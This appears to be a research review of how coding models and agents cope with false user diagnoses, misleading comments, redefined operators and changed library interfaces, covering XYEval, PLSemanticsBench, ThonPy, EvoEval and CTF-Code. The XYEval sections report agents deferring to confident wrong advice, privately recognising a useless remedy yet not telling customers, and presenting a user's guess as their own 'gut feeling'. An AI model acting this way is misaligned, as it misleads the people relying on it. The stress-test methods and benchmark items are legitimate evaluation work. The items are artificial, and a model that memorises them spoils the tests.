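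The model did best with its own analysis. An empty analysis generally did less harm than any of the altered ones, including one with just a single heading removed. Substituting an analysis of a different problem did the most harm, cutting the score on xCodeEval, a suite of contest problems, from 14.7 to 1.4 percent. Changing only details, such as numerical limits or output requirements, lowered the score on another suite, APPS, from 18.6 to 13.2 percent.

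The pattern is clearer in a companion test, where the model had to choose the better of two programs for each of 200 problems. Guessing would give 50 percent. The model chose correctly in 91 percent of cases with the right analysis. With an empty analysis it still beat guessing, at 68 percent, but it did no better than guessing with a corrupted analysis (49 percent) or one from another problem (43 percent).

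Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the model uses the content of its specification and not just the format. It does show that, but their training rewarded the model for relying on that content. The false text also appeared where the model's own analysis normally goes, and the model had no reason to treat text there as unreliable. A general-purpose model might give less weight to a wrong remark from a user.

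### How XYEval makes bad advice

Programmers speak of an XY problem when someone asks about an attempted solution, X, instead of the real problem, Y. For example, a driver whose engine rattles might ask how to install a louder stereo to drown out the noise. *XYEval*, by Wu, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), tests coding agents on this problem by adding a plausible but wrong suggestion to tasks from existing benchmarks, while leaving the code and tests unchanged.

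For SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the suggestions. It received the issue, the human fix and the tests that the fix makes pass, and it could explore the repository. The fix helped it choose something close but wrong: another file, a change that treats only the symptom, or a mistaken cause. Following the suggestion had to leave at least one of those tests failing. The suggestion also had to sound confident, so it began with "I think" and avoided words like "maybe" and "probably".

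In one issue from Django, a Python web framework, the validators wrongly accept usernames that end in a line break. The false suggestion is that a form field fails to clean its input, that the line break should be stripped there, and that the validators are working as designed. A patch based on this suggestion could look sensible but leave the validators broken.

Wu and colleagues found that 298 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified already contain a diagnosis from the person who reported the bug. Adding a false diagnosis to these issues would give the agent two conflicting ones, and part of any drop in performance might come from the conflict. The team therefore had Gemini 3.1 Pro separate the facts of each issue (the bug, the error messages, the steps to reproduce it) from the user's opinions, and replaced the opinions with the false diagnosis.

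This creates another possible confusion, because an agent might do worse simply for lack of the original diagnosis. Two comparisons make that unlikely to matter much (percent resolved):

| Issue text | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.2 | 78.0 |
| Split and reassembled, with the user's own diagnosis | 76.6 | 77.2 |
| Original plus false suggestion | 68.8 | 72.4 |
| Facts only plus false suggestion | 68.8 | 70.8 |

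Splitting and reassembling the text made almost no difference. Removing the user's diagnosis did not change Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 68.8 percent. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, removing it accounts for at most 1.6 of the 7.2 points lost. The comparison lacks a version with the facts alone and no suggestion of any kind.

The main measure is the relative change in score, with drops written as negative numbers. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, fell from 90.0 to 75.5 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a change of (75.5 − 90.0)/90.0, or −16.1 percent.

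### Results on SWE-bench

Four of the five models lost ground on both suites:

| Model | Verified, original (%) | Verified, false suggestion (%) | Relative change (%) | Pro, original (%) | Pro, false suggestion (%) | Relative change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.2 | 68.8 | −10.9 | 53.8 | 37.2 | −30.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.0 | 70.8 | −9.2 | 53.8 | 42.8 | −20.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.8 | 71.4 | −10.5 | 61.5 | 63.0 | +2.4 |
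| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0 | 75.5 | −16.1 | 71.0 | 59.5 | −16.2 |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5 | 64.0 | −20.5 | 57.5 | 48.0 | −16.5 |

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 ran on samples of 200 tasks from each suite, and Gemini 3.7 Flash ran on 200 from Pro. Even with samples this small, chance can't explain the larger drops. The published figures imply that, with the false suggestions, Claude failed 32 Verified issues it had solved without them and solved three it had failed, a net loss of about five times the paired standard error. GPT 5.5 failed 46 it had solved and solved 13 it had failed, a net loss of four to five standard errors.

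The small gain for Gemini 3.7 Flash on Pro could easily be chance. The model solved eleven tasks that it had failed before and failed eight that it had solved. Wu and colleagues also report a second measure, which covers only the tasks a model originally solved and which they describe as isolating the effect of the advice. On this measure, the same eight failures appear as a drop of 6.5 percent. But retesting only solved tasks produces a drop even when nothing has changed, so the changes over the full set of tasks are more trustworthy.

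Wu and colleagues conclude that relative drops are larger for more capable agents and on easier benchmarks. Their results give little support to the claim about capability. On Verified, the two models with the highest original scores had the largest drops, but GPT 5.5 started less than a point above Gemini 3.7 Flash and lost about twice as much. On Pro, the two weakest models lost the most.

The study also covers four other benchmarks, which test command-line work, customer service, the use of online tools, and expert-level exam questions. Averaged over all six benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.8 has the highest original score, about 74 percent, and the smallest relative drop, about 11 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash have the lowest original scores, about 69 percent, and the largest relative drops, 25 and 22 percent. This runs against the claim, but five models are too few to prove that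 capability protects against bad advice.

The results on the coding suites also give little support to the second claim. Verified is easier than Pro, but its average relative drop was smaller, at 13 percent compared with 16 percent.

The largest relative drop in the study, 46.7 percent, was on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score there fell from 67.4 to 36.0 percent. Comparisons between models are less exact on Terminal-Bench because each Gemini model received false suggestions that it had written itself, whereas Claude and GPT received suggestions written by Gemini 3.5 Flash. On SWE-bench, the suggestions for all models came from the same source.

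### What the agents did with the advice

A judge model marked where in the transcripts the agents disagreed with the user and where they accepted the false suggestion. Agents disagreed mostly in successful runs and accepted the suggestion almost only in failed ones. In failed runs on SWE-bench Verified, they usually accepted it early. Successful agents either spotted the error at once or came to disagree as they gathered evidence from their tools. The false suggestions barely changed the average number of steps, so agents were not failing because they took longer and ran out of turns.

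Accepting the suggestion is linked to failure, but this doesn't by itself show that acceptance caused the failure. On a hard issue, an agent may accept the suggestion because it has no better alternative, and it might have failed without any suggestion. The score comparison is stronger evidence that the advice caused failures, since the same model attempted the same issue with and without it.

In another test, Wu and colleagues ordered agents to follow the user's suggestions exactly. Gemini 3.1 Pro still resolved 50.2 percent of the Verified issues and Gemini 3.5 Flash 60.6 percent. The team attributes this to the agents running tests and correcting themselves. That probably happened in many cases, but some suggestions may also have been harmless. The generator was allowed to offer its best attempt when it could find no advice that would make a test fail, and a correct patch can sometimes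 include the suggested change. If some suggestions were harmless, the scores understate how often agents go wrong when the advice does lead to a bad fix.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) noticed that SWE-bench issues often contain the user's theory of the cause and that wrong theories misled agents. To test this in *MIRAGE-Bench*, they wrote issues with a reasonable but incorrect explanation, stopped an agent partway through its work, and asked other models for only the next step. A judge model, o4-mini, decided whether that step followed the evidence or the false explanation.

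Their published results combine these cases with flawed instructions for website tasks. In this combined group, the share of clearly wrong steps ranged from 20 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 49 percent for Qwen2.5 7B, excluding two DeepSeek models that the team could not test fully. These rates are weak evidence about finished code because Zhang and colleagues ran no tests on a final patch, and an agent that starts in the wrong file can still recover, as many did in XYEval. The judge also agreed with human labels on only 76 percent of 160 cases sampled from the whole benchmark.

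### General and specific warnings

Wu and colleagues tried two additions to the agents' instructions. The general warning explained the XY problem and told the agent to evaluate every suggestion critically. The specific warning quoted the false suggestion, called it a deliberate distractor and forbade the agent to follow it. The team tested both on the three Gemini models (percent solved):

| Benchmark and model | Original | False suggestion | With general warning | With specific warning |
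|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.2 | 68.8 | 68.6 | 78.2 |
| Verified, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.0 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 77.4 |
| Verified, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.8 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| Terminal-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.4 | 36.0 | 55.1 | 65.2 |
| Terminal-Bench, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 68.5 | 44.9 | 57.3 | 66.3 |
| Terminal-Bench, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 67.4 | 53.9 | 68.5 | 70.6 |

The general warning recovered half or more of the loss on Terminal-Bench but little or none on Verified. This may be because an agent can check the advice more easily on Terminal-Bench, where a wrong command or configuration file often fails visibly. On Verified, a wrong diagnosis in a large codebase can lead to a patch that runs without errors and even fixes the reported example.

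With the specific warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash returned to about their original scores on both benchmarks. This is good evidence that the false suggestion caused the drop, since it was still in the prompt. The exception is Gemini 3.7 Flash, which recovered only 2.1 of the 8.4 points it had lost on Verified. That result is doubtful because the paper also states that the team did not run this model with warnings on Verified.

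No real user could give the specific warning, because anyone who knew that the advice was false would leave it out. The warning also gives the agent extra information by ruling out one wrong answer. On the exam questions, all three models scored higher with a false hint and a specific warning than with neither.

The general warning is more practical, but it may also lead an agent to reject good suggestions, an effect the team did not measure. This matters because real bug reports contain many useful diagnoses. A fair test would mix true and false suggestions and count how often the agent rejects true ones and accepts false ones.

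### Poor filtering or too much deference

An agent that follows bad advice may not have noticed that the advice is bad, or it may have noticed and gone along with the user anyway. Researchers call the second behavior sycophancy, and Wu and colleagues attribute it to training that rewards models for agreeing with people.

The clearest evidence for deference comes from customer-service tasks in which a simulated customer proposes a useless remedy, such as an upgrade to business class. On average, the three Gemini models recognised the problem in their private reasoning in 92 percent of conversations, but in 23 to 34 percent of those cases they never told the customer. In a harder version, the customer gave up the idea only after a full explanation. Telling the agent to expect this and not give in reduced Gemini 3.7 Flash's relative drop on airline tasks from 53 to 16 percent. The instruction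 added no facts about flights or the airline's rules, so much of the loss must have come from how the agent handled disagreement.

On coding tasks, the evidence points more towards a failure to check than towards deference. Across their benchmarks, Wu and colleagues sorted the cases in which agents accepted a suggestion by apparent reason. In 54 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the model, the agent took the suggestion as fact without examining it. Agents appealed to the user's authority in only 2 to 10 percent of cases, though their stated reasons may not be their real ones. Claude Opus 4.8 was unusual in voicing doubts before complying in 19 percent of its cases.

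Agents also presented the user's ideas as their own. After a user wrongly blamed the "stack" method in the xarray library, Gemini 3.5 Flash blamed it too, calling this its "gut feeling". Such claims more than doubled when the prompt contained a false suggestion. An agent that mistakes the user's guess for its own hypothesis is not knowingly deferring to the user.

False text can also hurt performance when it doesn't come from a user. The comments and print messages in *CodeCrash* had no named author, and the wrong specifications in *SpecCoder* stood in for the model's own notes, so deference to a person can't easily explain those losses. A simpler explanation is that models give too much weight to any confident statement about the code and too little to the code itself. Such a statement is relevant and deserves attention until the evidence contradicts it, so "filtering" doesn't quite describe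 the ability models lack.

Experimenters could separate these explanations by putting the same false diagnosis in a user's message, an unsigned code comment and the output of an automated tool. If deference is the main cause, the user's message should do the most harm. Experimenters could also ask the agent for its own diagnosis before it edits anything, to see whether it follows the false one even when its own is correct. A comparison with human programmers would also be useful, since a colleague's confident but wrong diagnosis could easily slow them down, and none of these studies measured by how much.

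Agents' apparent deference to users' suggestions may come partly from the wording of the task. Some suggestions in XYEval say "we should update" a particular method, which an agent could read as an instruction. One agent concluded that the user's addition was an "override" of the original requirements. If that reading is reasonable, the suggestion may change which program is correct, and the item tests how an agent interprets a request as well as how it treats bad advice. Stating in the prompt that the user's diagnosis is only a guess would remove the ambiguity.

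## Redefined functions, operators and conventions

A model should reject a false hint that the code contradicts, but it has to follow a redefinition, however strange, because the new meaning is part of the task. If a prompt asks for the sum of the even numbers in a list and defines "even" as divisible by three, a model that adds up the numbers divisible by two has failed.

When a prompt redefines a concept, the new meaning and the usual one lead to different outputs, so a wrong answer can show whether the model fell back on the usual meaning or made some other mistake. Most experiments redefine something broader than a single word in one task, such as a built-in function, an arithmetic operator, list indexing or a library's interface.

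### Swapping two Python functions

Python lets a program swap the names of its built-in functions. After the line `len, print = print, len`, `print` measures length and `len` displays text. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, placed lines like this above ordinary functions. To display the length of `x`, the correct code is now `len(print(x))`. The usual `print(len(x))` would display `x` and then crash.

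The team downloaded 559 repositories from GitHub and picked 1,000 functions at random, each with a docstring and at least two built-in functions in its body. For each function, they chose two of these built-ins and wrote a line of code that swapped them. The prompt consisted of this line, the function's first line and its docstring. The original body was the wrong answer, and the same body with the two names exchanged was the right one.

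In the main experiment, the models did not write any code. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the text before it, so the probability of a whole body with tokens t₁, t₂ and so on is

$$P(\text{body}\mid\text{prompt})=\prod_i P(t_i\mid\text{prompt},t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

A model scored a point if it gave the right body a higher probability than the wrong one, and no model scored any points. In Meta's OPT family and OpenAI's GPT-3 family, larger models gave the wrong body a higher probability relative to the right one than smaller models did, a pattern known as inverse scaling. Size made little difference among Salesforce's CodeGen models, which had trained on code, and Google's FLAN-T5 models showed no clear trend. The larger of two OpenAI Codex models did better than the smaller, but two models are too few to show a trend.

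The models could have scored zero even if the swap line affected their predictions. The line might have made the correct body a thousand times more probable but still less probable than the familiar one. Measuring the probabilities of the same two bodies without the swap line would have shown how much effect it had. It would also have helped to explain the inverse scaling, because larger models are better at predicting ordinary code and may favour a familiar body for that reason alone.

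In a separate test, Miceli-Barone and colleagues showed four chat models both versions of each program and asked which was correct. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right less than 4 percent of the time, and two early Claude models were right 10 to 18 percent of the time. Scores this far below chance mean the models systematically chose the familiar version.

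These results are now mainly of historical interest. Direct replications on recent models are hard to find, and the closest later studies change operators or library functions instead. In those studies, larger and stronger models generally follow the new meaning more often, the reverse of the 2023 trend. A difference in method may explain part of the reversal, since the later models wrote out their answers, while most of the earlier ones only assigned probabilities to finished text.

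### Lists that start at one

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed a convention instead of a name. They told models to work in ThonPy, a fictional language identical to Python except that lists start at position 1 instead of 0. The models had to predict the output of programs and to write programs, using HumanEval problems for both. MATLAB and R also count from 1, so the convention was probably familiar to the models, just not in code that looks like Python.

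A model might fail in ThonPy because it missed or misread the new rule. To check, the team asked models for the output of very simple statements, such as print("qrstu"[4]). Python prints "u" because it counts from zero, while ThonPy prints "t". A model that answers "t" has understood the instruction, at least in an easy case.

GPT-4 usually did well on such checks across the study's 11 kinds of task, which also included arithmetic in other number bases and chess with rearranged pieces. It still did substantially worse under the changed rules than under the usual ones. The three other models (GPT-3.5, an early Claude and PaLM 2) also did worse under the changed rules, but some of them failed the checks too. In those cases, the drop is partly due to not understanding the rule. The check is imperfect for ThonPy because it requires running a tiny program, so a model could understand the rule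 and still get the answer wrong.

One-based indexing also makes some tasks harder. A model can't write ordinary Python and add one to every number in square brackets, because Python also uses square brackets to look up dictionary values by key, and the key 1 is still 1 in ThonPy. The model has to decide whether the rule applies at each pair of brackets. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not always make the changed tasks as difficult as the usual ones, and that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist.

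All four models are now obsolete, so how much their scores fell matters less than the experiment's design. Models that did better under the usual rules generally did better under the changed ones too, a finding that may well still hold. This pattern would be unlikely if their ordinary scores came from memory alone. The team concludes that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum.

### PLSemanticsBench

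*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on changed operators. Its benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, tests whether models can execute programs rather than write them, so the results are only indirectly relevant to code generation. In the main task, the model reads a program and gives the final value of every variable.

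The programs use a tiny subset of the language C, with whole-number variables, arithmetic, comparisons, if-else branches and while loops, but no functions or arrays. The prompt includes formal rules that define what every part of the language does. It tells the model to act as an interpreter, use only these rules and assume that they are correct. The rule for adding two numbers is

$$\frac{v_3=v_1+v_2}{\langle v_1+v_2,\ \sigma\rangle\rightarrow v_3}$$

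In the lower line, a program with variables in state σ reaches the expression v₁ + v₂ and replaces it with v₃. The upper line defines the number v₃. To redefine the plus sign, the team changes this definition so that "10 + 3" in the program evaluates to 7.

Each program comes in three versions. The standard version gives operators and keywords their normal meanings. In the swapped version, plus and minus trade meanings, as do "and" and "or", multiplication and division, "less than" and "greater than", and "equal" and "not equal". The third version replaces the operators and keywords with characters from the Caucasian Albanian script, a rare medieval alphabet, and the rules give these characters the normal meanings.

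The team also wrote the rules in two notations. Small-step semantics has 78 rules, each covering one small step, so an addition can need separate rules for evaluating the left side, evaluating the right side and adding the results. K semantics, named after the software framework that runs it, covers the same language in 36 broader rules.

The table shows the percentage of 162 short programs for which each model got every final value correct. The team adapted the programs from solutions to problems in HumanEval, MBPP and other collections. The first four models were prompted to write out their reasoning before answering, and the other seven are reasoning models.

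| Model | K: standard | K: swapped | K: new symbols | Small-step: standard | Small-step: swapped | Small-step: new symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70 | 2 | 48 | 68 | 4 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 77 | 8 | 56 | 69 | 3 | 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75 | 3 | 56 | 77 | 2 | 48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78 | 2 | 38 | 65 | 3 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Qwen 14B | 81 | 2 | 40 | 58 | 2 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Qwen 32B | 93 | 21 | 72 | 95 | 3 | 77 |
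| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Llama 70B | 88 | 2 | 58 | 89 | 2 | 59 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 71 | 82 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 41 | 84 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 79 | 94 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 | 99 | 98 | 100 |

Chance can't explain the large drops. Thimmaiah and colleagues ran the reasoning models three times, and the standard deviation between runs never exceeded 5.2 points. But the paper's title is too sweeping for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), which lost at most three points when the operators changed meaning. It could therefore set aside the usual meanings in short programs.

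### Comparing swapped and new symbols

Both altered versions require a model to look up what the symbols mean, but only the swapped symbols have familiar meanings that conflict with the rules. The drop in score from standard to new symbols therefore estimates the effect of unfamiliar notation, and the further drop from new to swapped symbols estimates the effect of that conflict. With the small-step rules, GPT-5-mini dropped 1 point with new symbols and another 20 with swapped symbols. QwQ 32B dropped 12 points and then another 79.

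This comparison probably understates the conflict, because the version with new symbols also changes more of the program, including the keywords, and makes its text longer. The median human-written program takes 142 tokens in that version and 81 in the other two. To check whether the losses came from splitting rare characters into several tokens, the team repeated the test with symbols that each take one token. GPT-4o-mini's scores fell slightly instead of rising. However, the team ran this check on only one fairly weak model, whose step-by-step score with the original rare characters and K rules was 18 percent in the check but 38 percent in the main results. The paper does not explain the difference.

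Step-by-step reasoning raised Llama 3.3 70B's score under K semantics from 29 to 75 percent with standard symbols and from 12 to 56 percent with new ones. The score stayed at 3 or 4 percent with swapped symbols, perhaps because the model still read each plus sign as addition.

A low final score doesn't mean that a model ignored the new rules throughout. One slip can ruin the answer, and the median human-written program takes about 20 steps. If a model makes an independent error on a share *e* of the steps, its chance of finishing correctly is

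$$(1-e)^{20}$$

QwQ's final score of 7 percent with swapped symbols would result from an error rate of only about 12 percent per step, and its score of 86 percent with new symbols from an error rate below 1 percent. Real errors aren't independent, and not every step involves a swapped operator, but the calculation shows how occasionally reverting to an operator's usual meaning can bring the final score close to zero.

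Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) inspected failures by hand in *PLSemanticsBench*, an earlier version of the paper, and found that models failed mainly because they did not use the new meanings of familiar operators. This supports the explanation that models apply the ordinary meanings out of habit. A count of wrong answers that exactly match those meanings would be stronger evidence.

With swapped symbols, QwQ scored 71 percent under the K rules but only 7 percent under the small-step rules. Habit alone doesn't explain this gap, because the plus sign was equally familiar in both. One possible reason is that the small-step rules use ordinary arithmetic signs to define the program's signs. When minus is redefined as plus, a model might also swap the signs in the definition, which would cancel the change. The K rules avoid this by writing built-in addition as "+Int". But o3-mini did better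 with the small-step rules than with the K rules, so this can't be the whole explanation.

### Longer programs and single steps

Redefinitions do more harm in longer programs. Thimmaiah and colleagues tested their three best models on 165 competition solutions (median length 106 lines) that a language model had translated into the small language, and on 165 randomly generated programs (median length 794 lines). With the K rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94 percent on the translated programs with standard symbols, 91 percent with new symbols and 85 percent with swapped ones. The corresponding scores on the random programs were 69, 49 and 26 percent.

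GPT-5-mini fell from 51 percent to 23 and 14 percent on the same random programs. Most of its loss there therefore comes from unfamiliar notation, whereas on short programs most of the loss came from the conflict between meanings. The new symbols also roughly double the length of the random programs, to a median of about 19,000 tokens, so the effects of length and unfamiliarity are hard to separate.

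In another task, the model doesn't have to track a long calculation. It sees one statement and the current values of the variables, and lists the rules that apply, in order. Under K semantics, o3-mini's score fell from 93 percent with standard symbols to 65 percent with swapped ones, and GPT-5-mini's fell from 92 to 83. Under the small-step rules, however, swapping the symbols changed most models' scores by a few points at most. According to the paper's summary, most models fail on this task when the operators are swapped, but half of the paper's results don't show this.

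In the hardest task, the model must give every rule and every intermediate value from start to finish. The top score in any version was 35 percent, by Gemini 2.5 Pro with swapped symbols and small-step rules. It scored 32 percent with standard symbols, so the main difficulty was producing a long, exact record rather than following a redefinition.

### Documentation that contradicts training

Libraries change far more often than programmers swap operators such as plus and minus. A new release can remove a function, rename it or change its inputs, and a model trained before the release will have learned the old interface. New documentation in the prompt then conflicts with what the model learned, just as a redefined operator would. Experiments that supply such documentation also require models to write code.

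Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, collected 270 real updates to eight Python libraries, all from releases after December 2023. In one update, SciPy removed its histogram function, so programs should call NumPy's version instead. Eleven models, including GPT-4o-mini and several sizes of CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder, wrote a short example using each updated function. The team measured how often the code adopted the change and, when it did, how often it ran.

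Given only a short description of each update, the models adopted the update in 74.6 percent of cases, and 42.6 percent of the programs that did so ran. If the two averages can be multiplied, about a third of all programs both adopted the update and ran. Adding the full documentation raised the share that ran to 66.4 percent. Asking models to reason first or to check their code against the documentation added about 11 points, and checking helped more than reasoning.

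Much of this failure seems to come from missing or misunderstood details rather than a habit of using the old interface. When models failed to adopt an update, they used the old interface in only 16.4 percent of cases and left out the required function in 42.1 percent. Among programs that adopted the update but crashed, wrong parameters were a common cause. Of the 270 updates, 97 introduced new functions, so the model had no old version to use. The large gain from full documentation also suggests that the models lacked information. The success rates may be too high, because code that runs is not necessarily correct.

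A smaller experiment more cleanly separates errors caused by using the old interface from other errors. In the 2026 workshop paper *Quantification du conflit entre mémoire paramétrique et mémoire contextuelle*, De Bosschere, Lyonnais and colleagues invented two versions of NumPy, Python's main library for numerical work. One capitalizes the first letter of every function name, so that np.mean becomes np.Mean, and the other adds "_v2" to the end of every name. Models from the Qwen3.5 family received the altered documentation and attempted up to 159 data-science problems, ten times each. The prompt included a warning that code ignoring the update would not work.

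The team ran each program with the altered library and then with ordinary NumPy. A program that works only with ordinary NumPy uses a sound method but the old names, which is direct evidence of seed regression. A program that fails with both has some other fault.

The largest model, with 35 billion parameters, solved 81 percent of the problems with ordinary NumPy. When the documentation explained the capital-letter rule, it solved 68 percent, and none of its failed programs would have worked with ordinary NumPy. When the documentation listed the new names without stating the rule, it solved about 36 percent. On another 23 percent or so, its program failed but would have worked with the old names, so using those names accounts for about half of the 45-point drop. The comparison is approximate because the team didn't finish every run and the conditions cover different numbers of problems.

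The "_v2" names caused less trouble than the capital letters. De Bosschere and colleagues suggest that a suffix is easier to add, or that it looks more like a real update. A capital letter could also look like a typing error in the documentation, and a programmer might "repair" it just as a model does. Real updates affect some functions and not others, so a model can't learn one rule for all of them. The scores are generous because each model had ten attempts, and one that returned to the old names in nine of them would still pass.

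### Whether people would also struggle

Unusual definitions are harder for people too. In the Stroop test, people are slower to name the colour of a word's ink when the word names a different colour. A programmer running code by hand with plus and minus swapped would surely make mistakes. So a drop in a model's score doesn't by itself show that the model lacks an ability people have.

None of these studies gave its redefined tasks to programmers, so this objection has no direct answer. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people might do worse under a time limit but could adapt if they had time to reason and revise. Similarly, on short programs, reasoning models such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed swapped operators far more often than models without reasoning training. More examples helped an older model, GPT-4, only partly. In Wu and colleagues' arithmetic tests, up to 16 worked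 examples reduced its drop in performance in unfamiliar number bases, but the improvement levelled off before the gap closed.

The controls rule out some simpler explanations. Wu and colleagues' quick questions about list positions test whether a model has understood the rule. Thimmaiah and colleagues used multiple-choice questions in which models matched each formal rule to a description in words, with closely related rules as the wrong options. Most models scored close to 100 percent, including on the swapped rules, and the weakest two reached 80 to 90 percent on one version of the test. So the models could generally read the rules they later failed to apply. But for both people and models, recognising one rule in a list is easier than remembering it at every step.

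The results with the new symbols rule out the idea that any unfamiliar system would have caused the same loss, but they don't show that a person would cope better with the swapped symbols. Wu and colleagues' arithmetic results help separate difficulty from familiarity. Models added numbers more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. Base 16 needs more new digits than base 11, so the number of new digits can't explain the pattern. Exposure during training is a better explanation, and familiarity would probably help a human programmer as well.

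### Redefinitions inside HumanEval and SWE-bench

Wu and colleagues' ThonPy experiment applies a redefinition to HumanEval tasks, but it changes a convention of the whole language, not a term in each problem. PLSemanticsBench uses programs based on HumanEval and MBPP solutions, but the model only has to execute them, not write them. Changing a rule in the task, such as "even" to "odd", also requires a different program, though the familiar words keep their usual meanings.

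None of these studies redefines a term inside a SWE-bench issue. This would be difficult because the existing code and tests rely on the normal meanings. If an issue redefined lists to start at 1, the agent would have to change the whole project or treat the new code as an exception, and the original tests could no longer show whether the result was correct. Renaming a project's own functions and variables throughout the repository avoids this problem, but it leaves the required behaviour unchanged. A fairer test of a redefinition might add a local convention, such as numbering the days of the week from Monday as 1 in one new module, and include new tests for that module. The agent would then have to follow the unusual rule there and the ordinary one everywhere else.

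## Small changes that require a different program

Researchers can also make a well-known solution wrong by changing a single requirement, without redefining any words. *UniCode* (Zheng, Lin et al., 2026) gives the example of the longest increasing subsequence, a standard exercise in which a program picks as many numbers as it can from a list, in order but with gaps allowed, so that each is larger than the last. From the list [3, 5, 5, 4, 6] it can pick at most three numbers, such as 3, 5 and 6. If the subsequence only has to be non-decreasing, equal numbers can follow each other, and the program can pick four: 3, 5, 5 and 6.

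The two problems look almost identical, and their programs can differ by a single comparison sign. A model that returns 3 for the altered version has given the seed problem's answer, which suggests seed regression. Larger changes enlarge the input or merge two problems into one. A memorised solution fails on these too, but the task is also harder, so a drop in score is weaker evidence of recall.

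### EvoEval, the forerunner

*Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?* (Xia, Deng and Zhang, 2024) introduces EvoEval, a benchmark of new problems that GPT-4 created from HumanEval problems. It has 100 problems for each of five changes that require a different program. The smallest change, called "subtle", replaces or inverts one requirement. For example, counting the vowels in a word becomes counting only the lowercase vowels. The other four changes add constraints, set the task in an unusual story, combine two problems or supply helper functions. GPT-4 also wrote the solutions and tests, and the researchers checked each problem by hand.

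Across 51 models, the average relative drop was 78.1 percent for combined problems, 58.7 percent for added constraints, 50.2 percent for stories, and about 5 percent each for subtle changes and helper functions. The figure for subtle changes is misleading because it compares 100 altered problems with all 164 in HumanEval, and the 100 original problems were easier than the rest. The drop was 24.0 percent when the altered problems were compared only with their originals.

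Xia and colleagues also tested two rewordings of HumanEval that left the task unchanged, one longer and one shorter. These lowered the scores of instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, by 3.4 and 4.0 percent on average, while the scores of base models, which lack that training, rose slightly. Small changes of meaning lowered scores far more than these complete rewordings did, so sensitivity to wording can't be the main cause. Recall is one remaining explanation. Another is that the subtle versions are harder than their seeds, since the team judged them to be about as difficult but did not measure this.

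### The smallest edit with the largest effect

In *Success is in the Details*, Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to change each problem's solution as much as possible while changing its wording as little as possible. They started from the 215 easy problems in LiveCodeBench, of which OpenAI's o1-mini solved 95.6 percent. Three OpenAI models each proposed five altered versions of every problem. The team kept a version only if its edit distance from the original, *D_Q*, was at most 0.13, meaning roughly that no more than 13 percent of the characters differed.

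Four programmers with medals from a major student programming contest then checked whether each version had a solution, whether it needed a different program and whether its difficulty had changed. From the versions that passed, the team chose the one with the highest value of

$$D_S - 1.2\,D_Q$$

where *D_S* measures how much the new solution differs from the old one, using a neural network's numerical representation of each program. The result is CTF-Code (short for "counterfactual"), a set of 186 pairs.

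In one seed problem, three cards marked a, b and c lie in some order, and the program must decide whether swapping at most one pair can produce "abc". The altered version allows swapping only adjacent cards. This changes the answer for just one of the six possible orders, "cba", which needs a swap of the two outer cards. The tests detect the difference because the original input lists all six orders. Luo and colleagues generally kept the original inputs and ran the new solution on them to get the new expected outputs.

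Most models scored more than 10 percent lower on the altered problems, and many dropped by more than 15 percent. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 dropped less, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better on the altered problems than on the originals. Within the Qwen2.5-Coder family, larger models had smaller drops. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but the pattern matches the results on swapped operators, where stronger models also handled the change better.

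Luo and colleagues report that the most frequent error was solving the original problem, which is seed regression, but they don't give its rate. They also found models confusing lists with sets, checking conditions in the wrong order and missing boundary cases, especially in unusual variants and in problems with many separate cases. Those errors suggest that some altered problems were harder, even though the annotators had checked for changes in difficulty.

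The annotators excluded proposed versions that changed the wording of a problem without changing its answer. These would have made a good control, because scores on them would have shown how much of the drop came from just editing a familiar text. In one such version, the player could reverse any stretch of cards. Reversing two adjacent cards swaps them, and reversing all three swaps the outer pair, so the answer is the same as in the seed problem for all six orders.

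### Training on altered pairs

Luo and colleagues then trained models on similar changes. GPT-4 Turbo altered the tasks in Evol-Instruct, an existing set of about 110,000 training examples, and the team added 30,000 of the most varied results to the original set. They did the same on a smaller scale with another set, OSS-Instruct. For DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, the closest published comparison is Magicoder, which other researchers trained from the same base model. The last two columns follow from the published scores:

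| Model and training | Original (%) | Altered (%) | Fall in points | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, Evol-Instruct | 76.3 | 59.9 | 16.4 | 21 |
| The same, plus altered tasks | 79.5 | 60.8 | 18.7 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, OSS-Instruct | 75.5 | 58.6 | 16.9 | 22 |
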